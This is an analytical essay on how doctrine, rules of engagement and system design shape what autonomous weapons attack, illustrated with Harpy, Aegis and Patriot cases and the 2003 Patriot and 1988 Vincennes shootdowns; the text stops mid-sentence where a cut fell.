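# Doctrine, Command and Design in the Control of Autonomous Weapons

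## What does it mean to say that doctrine controls a weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. Armed forces have owned such weapons for about half a century. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, lists the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system on American warships, the Patriot air-defence missile, and drones of the Israeli Harpy type. In some conditions, each can complete an attack without a person firing the individual shot. Some soldiers and scholars think that what an autonomous weapon does in war depends less on how engineers built it than on the orders, teaching and habits of the force that uses it. They disagree with the focus of much of the public argument, which is about how good the weapon's sensors are, whether its software can tell a soldier from a farmer, and whether anyone can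 call it back.

### The official definitions

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but much of the debate uses American wording. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for attack, and engaging it means attacking it. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can stop it, because nobody has to approve the attack.

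A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has already selected. It may do nearly everything else alone, including tracking the target, timing the shot and steering the last stretch of the flight. A specific target group means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, since a model of tank is too broad to count. The term is still vague. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), imagines a commander who sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected.

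These categories don't depend on how sophisticated the machine is. The Congressional Research Service observes that they rest mainly on the operator's role. CNAS (2021) describes the US Navy's Bat of 1945 as an autonomous, radar-guided glide bomb. Under the directive it would be semi-autonomous, because a person chose the ship and the bomb only homed in on it. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), call the official definition functional rather than physical, and argue that it should therefore cover software that picks targets for other weapons as well as the weapons themselves. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

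Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The Department of Defense directive classes them as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics and procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a crew fires the same missile into mixed traffic without those procedures, it may well hit something that nobody chose. The official classification therefore already depends partly on how people use the weapon, although this does not yet prove anything about conduct.

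US policy does not require a person to approve every attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators keep citing such a requirement when none exists. The US directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service interprets this as covering decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, all of which people can make hours before an attack.

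### One weapon and the people around it

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile, that Israel has had since the early 1990s for destroying air-defence radars. After a crew launches it, it flies to an area and circles. When its seeker picks up a suitable radar, it dives and detonates. According to the think tank CEPA, it can circle for up to nine hours and attacks only within a holding area and a radio-frequency range that an operator chose beforehand.

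Those two choices are settings, which are limits that the user picks and the machine enforces. A design constraint is a limit that the user in the field cannot easily change. The Harpy homes on radio emissions, so no order will make it detect a bus parked beside the radar. In newer weapons the constraint may lie in the training data. Horowitz, interviewed for ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, describes a loitering munition carrying an algorithm trained on something very specific, such as Russian tanks. A crew that wanted it to look for a different vehicle would need new software.

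Rules of engagement are orders from a competent authority saying when, where, against whom and how troops may use force. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that rules for a machine might include a geographical zone, a list of authorised tasks, time checks, and advance permission or refusal for particular targets. For the Harpy, a rule might confine attacks to a coastal strip and exclude the frequencies that the civil airport uses. The crew can enter that rule as a holding area and a frequency range. The Harpy has no setting for a rule against attacking any radar with civilians within 300 metres, so the crew can obey that rule only by first checking for civilians some other way, or by not launching.

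Doctrine is broader and changes more slowly. It is what an armed force officially teaches about how it fights or, in a phrase Vestner quotes, "institutionalized beliefs about what works in war and military operations". One air force might teach its crews to send Harpies over known radar sites a few minutes before a bombing raid. Another might teach them to keep Harpies over a whole region all day so that enemy crews are afraid to switch their radars on. Even if both air forces had identical rules of engagement, their Harpies would encounter very different things.

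Vestner counts culture among the elements of doctrine, because a service's members learn from doctrine who they are. Here, command culture means the less official habits, incentives and expectations that shape what commanders and crews do, regardless of what is in the manuals. If a commander asks every evening how many radars the unit destroyed, but never how many Harpies came down without attacking anything, the holding areas will probably grow without any written order to enlarge them.

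The same restriction, such as a requirement that a person approve each strike, can sit in any of these places. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), a report by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, links this requirement to uncertainty about when and where a loitering munition will strike in areas full of civilians. Many current models reportedly have it. The requirement is a design constraint if it is in locked code, and a setting if it is an option in a menu. If it exists only in the manual, a tired crew in a hurry can skip it.

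Outsiders often cannot tell which of these they are looking at. Just Security's Tan says that some weapons able to act autonomously are "fielded as semi-autonomous systems by doctrine and policy alone". His main example is the Altius drone from the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the drone's operator makes the final decision to attack. But Tan attributes this restraint to system design as well as operating procedure, so the Altius is not a clear case of restraint by doctrine and policy alone. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the British Parliament, Tom Watts describes weapons with "latent autonomous functions" and asks the government to publish more about how people work with them. Without this information, it is hard to say whether a force's restraint would last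 if its orders changed.

### Two strengths of the claim

To test whether doctrine controls a weapon, we can define the weapon's behaviour as what it attacks, where, when, and with what error. The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This definition measures error largely against intention. A commander who means to hit every transmitter in a valley will have fewer unintended engagements than one who means to hit only missile radars, even if the weapon strikes the same places. So it makes sense to count mistakes of fact as well, such as an attack on a civilian transmitter that the weapon misidentified as military, whatever the commander intended.

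The weak form of the claim that doctrine controls a weapon is that design determines what the weapon can do and command chooses among those options. This is hard to deny but doesn't settle much. The strong form is the empirical, and possibly false, claim that rules and command explain more of the variation in conduct than design does across the weapons and orders that armed forces actually use.

*Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay in The American Mind, makes a confident case for control by command. Commanders already govern force through weapons control statuses, which are standing orders about how sure a unit must be before it fires, and the essay proposes governing autonomous weapons the same way. In its examples, a commander could reasonably let a machine attack warships without asking in the Taiwan Strait, in a declared war zone with little civilian shipping, but the same machine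 in downtown Tehran should wait for a person to authorise each engagement. This is mostly an argument about who *should* be in charge. It also depends on design more than the essay admits, because the Taiwan example works only if the machine can reliably recognise a warship.

Americans for Responsible Innovation take nearly the opposite view. In an April 2026 paper addressed to Congress, they write that once a system is in service, "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed". They reason from the difference between programmed and trained software. Engineers wrote the rules inside Aegis and Patriot, and could trace afterwards why a given input led to a given output. A machine-learning system learns its own rules from examples. When conditions are unfamiliar, it can be both wrong and confident, and its operators can't be relied on to catch the error in time. For instance, a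 model trained on overhead images of Houston would do badly over Germany or Russia. They add that doctrine tends to adapt to whatever capabilities a force has bought. If that is right, some of doctrine's apparent influence is really the indirect influence of the machine.

Some rough arithmetic shows how both camps can look at one weapon and disagree. Suppose a Harpy-like munition searches an area of A square kilometres for T hours. Harmless transmitters come on the air there at a rate of r per square kilometre per hour, and the seeker mistakes a harmless transmitter for a target with probability p. As long as the numbers are small, the expected number of wrong attacks per flight is about

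r × A × T × p

In a hypothetical case, a weapon encounters one harmless transmitter per 10,000 square kilometres per hour, and its seeker has a 5% chance of mistaking each one for a target. A two-hour search of 400 square kilometres would then produce about 4 wrong attacks per thousand flights, and a nine-hour search of 1,600 square kilometres about 72. A commander who orders the longer, wider search multiplies the errors by eighteen without changing the weapon. But engineers could cancel that increase by making the seeker eighteen times less likely to err.

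Because the terms multiply, no fixed share of the result can be attributed to command or to design. The strong form of the claim can only mean that, in practice, the terms commanders choose (A, T, and r through the choice of place) have varied more than p has. In the same terms, the objection about trained software is that p changes when the weapon is moved to new terrain, and the commander who moves it may not know by how much.

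### Comparing rules and comparing machines

This suggests two comparisons. One is between the same type of weapon under tight rules and then under loose ones, and the other is between different types of weapon under the same rules.

For the second, the Harpy can be compared with the American HARM missile, which is also built to destroy air-defence sites. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, drawing on the analyst Paul Scharre, explains that a person directs a homing missile such as the HARM, which then has only a short flight in which to find its target, whereas a loitering munition can search for sites that nobody has located yet. If both crews were ordered to destroy the air-defence radars in one valley and nothing else, the Harpy would have far more time in which to encounter something unexpected. The Harop, a later Israeli weapon from the same family,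 has a camera that a remote operator uses to pick the target, so its crew could see the bus under the same orders.

If the strong form is right, the first comparison should usually show the bigger differences in conduct. If oversight is largely fixed before a weapon enters service, the second comparison should usually show the bigger differences, and tightening the rules on a badly designed weapon should help only a little. A rule may also work well on machines that have a setting for it and hardly at all on the rest, in which case whether rules or design matter more would depend on the weapon.

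War seldom provides clean comparisons, because rules, enemies and machines usually change together. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can keep operating when jamming cuts its radio link and can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS's Bondar and Mande say that Russia has developed it without the ethical and regulatory limits that Western forces accept. If the V2U turned out to hit the wrong things more often than a Western drone, the cause might be its software, permissive orders, or the jamming that made the software attractive. It would be hard to tell which, because all three were present together.

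Policy and design also influence each other. Tan concedes in Just Security that restrictive policies often derive from technical limitations, so a strict rule may exist only because the machine is unreliable. The Department of Defense, in turn, requires engineers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise judgment, which makes some design features a result of policy.

A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded the drones had chosen their own targets. The manufacturer, STM, rejects that account and says human operators carry out the drone's strikes. A disputed case like this can't support either side until someone establishes what the crew told the weapon to do.

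The most informative cases are therefore those in which one factor changed too quickly for the others to follow, such as when crews received a new order but kept flying the same aircraft against the same enemy, or when a unit received a software fix mid-campaign but its orders stayed the same.

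## How does a commander's order become a machine's setting?

It is hard to tell whether an order changed what a weapon did without knowing how the order reached the weapon. The chain from a treaty to a missile launch has roughly seven steps: the law of war, national policy, rules of engagement, theatre instructions, a weapons control status, the system's settings, and the engagement itself. Different people decide at nearly every step, working from what those above them wrote. Naval air defence is probably the easiest place to follow the whole chain, because its crews have entered orders into computers since at least the 1980s.

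Suppose a government sends a warship to protect tankers in a strait that airliners cross all day. The government wants the ship to stop air attacks and leave the airliners alone.

### From the treaty to the theatre

States make the law of war through treaties and long-standing practice. This law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to take precautions, and not to attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. No treaty gives a figure for "excessive". Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, holds that the law allows only people, not weapons, to make such legal determinations. People further down the chain therefore have to turn a judgement into something definite enough to act on, and part of the judgement can be lost each time.

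In the United States, senior Pentagon officials make the next decision. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09 in 2012, records that Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved its replacement, which took effect in January 2023. Much of the text concerns how engineers build and test weapons, and none of it would tell the captain in the strait which aircraft to fire at. The Department of Defense requires rigorous checks of hardware and software as well as realistic trials, and it excludes mines, unguided munitions and cyber capabilities from the directive.

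According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), the US Secretary of Defense approves standing rules of engagement, a common template for everything from peacekeeping to war, and can issue extra rules for one theatre, mission or operation. Boddens Hosang, a senior lawyer at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, explains in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021) that NATO and the European Union keep catalogues of sample rules, many with blanks for planners to fill in. A blank for an area or a class of target is about as close as a legal text gets to a machine's setting.

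Boddens Hosang also points out that necessity and proportionality do not normally appear in the text of the rules, though everyone understands that they apply to all use of force in the operation. An officer in a ship's control room can apply these unwritten principles, but a programmer who turns only the written rules into code will omit them.

Commanders in the theatre then add their own instructions, which can be stricter than the law. Boddens Hosang gives the example of a directive that forbids artillery to fire unless someone can see the target. The law doesn't require this, but a commander may want it for political reasons. The directive governs how troops may use the weapon, but it doesn't tell them how to aim it or how the observer should talk to the gunners. The rules have usually become shorter by the time they reach the person who fires. Combat pilots carry a summary in their special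 instructions, and soldiers get a simplified card whose contents differ from the actual rules.

Armed forces make up for the missing detail by training people. *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (Martins, 1994), a thesis by a US Army lawyer, is subtitled "A Matter of Training, Not Lawyering". A soldier with a short rules-of-engagement card has also been through months of exercises and has a sergeant to ask. A machine has only what its engineers built in and what its crew enters, so anything the force normally leaves to training has no effect on the machine unless someone makes it explicit.

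### Hold, tight and free

In the strait, the order might by now say that the ship may fire on aircraft and missiles attacking the tankers and must not endanger civil air traffic. The commander responsible for air defence in the area compresses this further, into a weapons control status. There are three:

- **Weapons hold:** fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- **Weapons tight:** fire only at contacts positively identified as hostile.
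- **Weapons free:** fire at any contact not positively identified as friendly.

The difference between tight and free lies in what happens to the unknowns. An airliner whose transponder the ship fails to read is neither hostile nor friendly on the crew's screens. Under weapons tight the crew must leave it alone, and under weapons free they may shoot it down, subject to the other rules in force. (The status is separate from the warning status, which is an estimate of how likely an attack is.)

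One word is quick to send and hard to mishear, which matters when several ships and aircraft need the same order at once. But the word doesn't specify the criteria for identifying a contact. A commander might require a visual sighting, accept a radar emission that matches a known enemy type, or treat any fast aircraft heading for the ship as hostile. If the commander relaxes those criteria while the status stays at tight, the ship will fire at some contacts that it would have left alone the day before.

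Machines take part in identification well before anyone fires. A US Navy training text, *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, describes a cruiser some 300 nautical miles off a hostile country at two in the morning. An alarm sounds because a receiver has picked up a radio emission, and the equipment compares it with radar types stored in its memory. The ship's own radar picks up a faint return moments later. By then, the tactical action officer, who is responsible for the ship's weapons when the captain is absent, is already looking at a label for the contact. If somebody ashore entered the wrong radar types months earlier, the officer can follow the status exactly and still fire at the wrong aircraft.

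### Doctrine as a line in a computer

Aegis, in service since 1983, is the combat system that links radar, computers, displays and weapons on American cruisers and destroyers. Its crews use the word "doctrine" in a much narrower sense than armies do. A doctrine statement is an if-then rule that tells the system how to treat a class of contacts. The crew enters it in advance, and the captain approves it. The Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes the general function as manually inserting doctrine "to adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats and surroundings.

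Real statements are secret, but an invented one for the ship in the strait could look like this:

> IF the contact is an aircraft or a missile
> AND its speed is above 500 knots
> AND its range is under 20 nautical miles
> AND its course will bring it within 2 nautical miles of the ship
> AND its identity is hostile or unknown
> THEN engage it automatically.

The weapons control status goes into the identity line. Under weapons free, the line can stay as it is. Under weapons tight, the captain has to delete "or unknown". Under weapons hold, the last line might become "alert the operator", perhaps with a separate, much narrower rule for missiles about to hit the ship, since self-defence is still allowed.

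The commander's one-word order doesn't include any of the three numbers, so the crew has to supply them. Airliners mostly cruise a little below 500 knots and many anti-ship missiles fly a little above it, but a strong tailwind can push an airliner above 500 knots. If a nervous crew lowers the speed threshold to 400 knots to be safe, nearly every airliner that flies towards the ship and fails to identify itself will meet the conditions, even though nobody at headquarters has changed anything.

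A height condition would separate airliners from anti-ship missiles much better, because airliners cruise at around 35,000 feet and many of the missiles fly just above the sea. Whether the crew can add one depends on the equipment. The main Aegis radar measures height, but many other ships in the early 1990s relied on a smaller self-defence system built around the Seasparrow missile. *An Operational Computer Program to Control Self Defense Surface Missile System Operations*, a 1991 paper by Charles Roe of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, reports that this system's search radar gave no estimate of height, so the program used a fire-control radar to measure it when one was free. With the search radar alone, a crew could not have set the system to follow a sensible order to spare anything above 20,000 feet.

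Roe describes a new program, separate from Aegis, that shows how such rules work inside a computer. The program first evaluates unknown as well as hostile contacts and determines which count as threats, using their identity, category, movements and emissions, and how close they will pass to the ship. Then it ranks the threats by how much time remains to engage each one. Finally it applies "engagement doctrine", which the operator can vary by sector around the ship, and chooses a weapon, the number of missiles, and whether to pass the target on automatically or semi-automatically. The Navy's requirements for the program listed rules of engagement among the inputs to that choice, along with the weather and the number of missiles left.

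So a rule can also determine how much humans are involved. The captain in the strait might choose automatic fire for the sector facing the hostile coast and semi-automatic fire for the sector under the air route. Whether the ship's defences were autonomous would then depend on the direction a contact came from.

### From a signature to a veto

Roe's program has three modes. Roughly, a person carries out each step in manual mode; in semi-automatic mode, the machine prepares and a person takes the decisive step; and in automatic mode, the machine goes ahead unless someone stops it.

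One ship can operate at both ends of this range on the same day. *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young 1992), a Virginia Tech master's project, describes how Aegis ships of the time fired their weapons. To fire a long-range Tomahawk at another ship, an operator worked out a plan and the captain signed a paper copy. For the shorter-range Harpoon, an officer had to turn a key. An incoming missile may leave no time for either step. Roe says a self-defence engagement typically lasts 20 to 70 seconds from detection to the end. A missile flying at 560 knots covers about 3 nautical miles in 20 seconds and 11 in 70.

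In automatic mode, the operator's role is mainly to veto. The operator of Roe's system can order it to hold fire or break off an engagement, and can override it in any mode at any time. The program also cancels an engagement order if the contact's identity changes to friendly. But a veto only helps if someone notices the mistake in time, and Roe mentions that some operators of the existing equipment were already "severely overloaded". Boddens Hosang observes of defensive systems in general that once the weapon has fired, the operator can shut the system down to prevent further shots but cannot intervene in that one. He regards this kind of oversight as significantly different from actual control. Crews with working vetoes shot down friendly aircraft with Patriot batteries in 2003 and an airliner from the cruiser *Vincennes* in 1988.

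### Who writes which part

Young's account of Aegis shows that although the captain had full authority over the weapons, engineers had decided what the captain would see when using that authority. A computer element called Command and Decision holds the ship's picture of its surroundings, along with its threat and weapons doctrine. The ship cannot engage a contact missing from that element's database. The captain can order an attack only on the basis of what the console shows, and in the version Young studied, warnings from beyond the horizon reached the console only if somebody typed them in.

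The crew could not rewrite the software either, though they could change the doctrine statements it used. Young explains that the software arrived in a form that computers could run but sailors could not edit, so a laboratory ashore had to make any repair or change.

The Navy's specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, calls for a volume on what the combat system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes, so that officers can develop their ship's doctrine from it. With narrow exceptions, it forbids the manual's writers to recommend how to use the system tactically, and with good reason, because tactics are the commander's business. But this means that the people who know the machine best only describe its limits, while officers who have never seen the code write the rules. If the writers don't mention that the system tends to confuse two kinds of contact, the captain will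 probably approve a rule that depends on telling them apart.

The boundary between the two groups can also move. Roe writes that his program's rules for selecting a weapon were "generally embedded in the program", and he wanted operators to have more say over doctrine in later versions. He also reports that the project was considering using artificial intelligence to make key changes to doctrine as conditions changed. The same rule could therefore be a design constraint in one version of the software, a setting in the next, and determined by the software itself in a third.

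The settings depend on both doctrine and design. Engineers decide which settings exist, what values they can take and how reliably the machine enforces them, and commanders choose the values. An outsider who knows only the hardware therefore can't tell what a ship will fire at.

### The same setting in two places

The same machine can produce very different results depending on where it is used. Suppose a drone attacks anything its classifier labels as a military vehicle. The classifier correctly detects 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. The drone examines each vehicle once.

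If there are M military and C civilian vehicles in the search area, the expected number of correct attacks is 0.95 × M and the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.01 × C. The share of attacks that are wrong is

0.01 × C / (0.01 × C + 0.95 × M)

A commander first sends the drone to a front line with 50 military and 50 civilian vehicles, then to a town with 5 military and 995 civilian vehicles. In the last three rows of the table, the drone stays in the town and the commander tries different remedies.

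| Invented case | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 | 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 | 0.5 / 48 = 1% |
| Town | 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 | 0.01 × 995 = 9.95 | 9.95 / 14.7 = 68% |
| Town, half the false-alarm rate | 4.75 | 0.005 × 995 = 4.975 | 4.975 / 9.725 = 51% |
| Town, human check that removes 90% of errors | 4.75 | 0.1 × 9.95 = 0.995 | 0.995 / 5.745 = 17% |
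| Town, a hundredth of the false-alarm rate | 4.75 | 0.0001 × 995 = 0.0995 | 0.0995 / 4.85 = 2% |

The drone and its software are identical in the first two rows. The results differ because of the base-rate effect, in which even a small rate of false alarms produces more errors than hits when real targets are rare. A commander who sees only the 95% and the 1% in a test report cannot know which of the two results to expect. Engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate about two-hundredfold to bring the town down to the front line's 1%.

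This supports the view that command matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that it matters more than design. In the table, the human check has exactly the same effect as a tenfold better classifier, and a hundredfold better classifier does much better than either. Determining which remedy is more realistic would require empirical evidence beyond this arithmetic. The assumptions about the human check are also generous, because it removes nine errors in ten and never rejects a real target. If operators approved everything the machine proposed, the figure would stay at 68%.

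The steep rise in the share of wrong attacks could mislead, because it is partly due to the town having so few valid targets. The number of wrong attacks per thousand vehicles examined only about doubles, from 5 to 10. The example could also mislead by holding the error rates constant when the drone moves, since a trained classifier may well do worse on unfamiliar ground.

Work describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small flying weapon that the United States developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt for hidden missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles, and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. The tests were successful, but Pentagon leaders never put the weapon into service because they worried about unintended attacks, especially if the search grew wider or longer. They could have approved it with a strict rule that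 commanders set a small search area and a short search time. Work mentions a data link as another solution, which would have let an operator step in but would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

### Rules written for the weapon

If so much depends on settings, rules of engagement (ROE) might have to cover them too. Boddens Hosang argues that the classic system can cope with autonomous weapons but may eventually need some customisation, "moving from operator-oriented to weapon-specific ROE". Traditional rules set out what a person may do and leave the operation of the weapon to training. With an autonomous weapon, the person's last decision may be to switch it on, so a rule about what the operator may attack has less effect.

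For the ship in the strait, an operator-oriented rule could be "you may engage aircraft that show hostile intent". A weapon-specific rule might allow the missile system to fire automatically at missiles, but not aircraft, within 10 nautical miles, in the two sectors facing the hostile coast, until midnight. A crew could enter most of the second rule directly as settings. An investigator could later compare that rule with the ship's recorded settings, which is much easier than reconstructing what an officer took "hostile intent" to mean.

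Such specific rules have serious drawbacks, though. A force with forty kinds of autonomous weapon might need forty sets of rules, and a software update could make any of them obsolete. The lawyers and staff officers who write them would need to understand each machine in some detail. Work's principles already include a similar requirement for anyone who authorises such a weapon, who must have enough information about its expected performance, the doctrine for its use, the target and the surroundings. A precise rule can also produce the wrong result. Under the invented rule, a pilot in difficulty who strays into one of the two sectors is safe only if the system can tell an aircraft from a missile, whereas an officer applying the vaguer rule might recognise that the pilot was there by accident.

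The change may also be smaller than it sounds, because ships' crews have been writing weapon-specific rules for decades, in the form of doctrine statements. The difference would be that ministers, lawyers and senior commanders would write or approve some of the values themselves, whereas now they may never see them.

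## What do air-defence accidents show?

Near-autonomous weapons have been used in combat longest in air defence, because an incoming missile often leaves too little time for a person to work out each shot. Accidents are the best-documented part of this history. After a crew shoots down a friendly or civilian aircraft, investigators reconstruct what the computer displayed, what the crew had learned and which orders applied, and they often publish at least a summary. Nobody does this for the thousands of aircraft that crews correctly left alone, so the accidents are better evidence of how failures happen than of how often they happen.

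Two of the most studied air-defence accidents involve the Patriot, a missile system the US Army has used since the early 1980s. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve its operators' vigilance after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto engagements.

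### The Tornado

The Patriots were in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, notes that they had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry, describes how a Patriot missile battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched the profile that the battery's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. The battery crew's screen showed a symbol for such a missile heading straight for them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should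 answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and their missile hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet, killing both men aboard.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army had fitted the system to its operators, puts the time at less than ten seconds. Neither source explains the difference, which matters for judging the crew because they could have called another unit in a minute but not in ten seconds.

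IFF failed in two ways. The Tornado's transponder did not respond on the encrypted channel, probably because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted channel that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The RAF board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the battery's crew more likely to recognise the Tornado.

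The board lists "autonomous" operation of the battery among the causes, meaning that the soldiers were cut off from headquarters, not that the machine was working without them. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* quotes an Army briefing that urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", where the word may have had the same meaning.

The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide. The board considered them far too broad and thought they should have been narrowed to fit the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that the Tornado's track would probably have been reclassified if the Patriot crew had waited. But the crew's training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

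Investigators for Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement, according to a Pentagon news story, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but also counted the rules as a cause because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

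### The F/A-18

On 24 March, a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired an anti-radar missile and disabled the battery. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover. In an account reposted by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, described operators watching spurious ballistic missiles appear on their screens. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, wrote in his last email home that avoiding American Patriots was a top concern.

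Hawley writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot, so batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a newer type that uses its own seeker to find the target as it closes in. With no missile to find, it hit White's F/A-18 and killed him.

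In this rare case, commanders changed an order within days while the machines and crews stayed much the same. The new order did not prevent a second shootdown. It had moved the human decision to a step that the tactical director did not realise, or forgot in the moment, was a decision to fire.

That is Hawley's account, and others give the operators a larger role. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Kelsey Atherton cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, according to which the Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that military investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details. If Hawley is right, the Patriot behaved as an autonomous weapon,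 whereas by the Center for Naval Analyses' account a person approved the shot but provided almost no check on the system's recommendation.

The two sides also differ over blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that no disciplinary action was warranted. Perhaps senior officers rejected the board's recommendation.

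The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, then barred their crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the campaign. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask permission, so the rule had in effect put the Patriots out of action. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at the troops they were protecting.

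### Two engagements out of eleven

US Patriots carried out 11 engagements in the campaign, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley's 2007 report calls this fratricide rate, 18% of engagements, unacceptable.

The Defense Science Board compares the same events with the number of friendly flights. During the 30 days in which the nine missile attacks occurred, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The roughly 60 Patriot units deployed potentially had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. They shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

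Both figures are correct, but the 18% is partly due to how few enemy missiles there were. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 1%. The same base-rate effect makes a drone more error-prone in a town than at the front. The board judged the missile defence itself a substantial success. It objected that operating largely automatically, with crews taught to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

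A stricter rule protecting aircraft would not have prevented either shootdown unless it also required crews to doubt the computer's label. The Patriots already had no role against aircraft, and in both cases the computer had labelled the aircraft a missile. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, called for stricter rules at the time, arguing in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that a system unable to tell a missile from an aircraft needs "much more restrictive rules of engagement".

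The Army's later rules may have the same weakness. According to Atherton, the Army's manual now lets Patriot crews engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. If the system made the same misclassifications today, both aircraft lost in 2003 would be treated as missiles.

### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

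In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* misread correct data from the ship's combat system. The ship was in the Persian Gulf to help protect tankers during the Iran–Iraq War. Another American ship there, the frigate *Stark*, had not fired back when an Iraqi aircraft hit it with two missiles in May 1987, killing 37 sailors.

The official inquiry into the later accident, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He explains that the *Stark* attack led to revised rules of engagement, which made clear that commanders could act on signs of hostile intent without waiting to be fired on, and that they had an "unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people". The United States also warned airlines that aircraft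 ignoring calls from its ships could be at risk.

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The Airbus flew towards the ship inside a commercial air corridor, three or four miles from its centreline, and did not answer the ship's radio calls. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide what to do after learning of the contact. He ordered his crew to fire, and all 290 people aboard the airliner died.

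The crew made two important errors about the aircraft:
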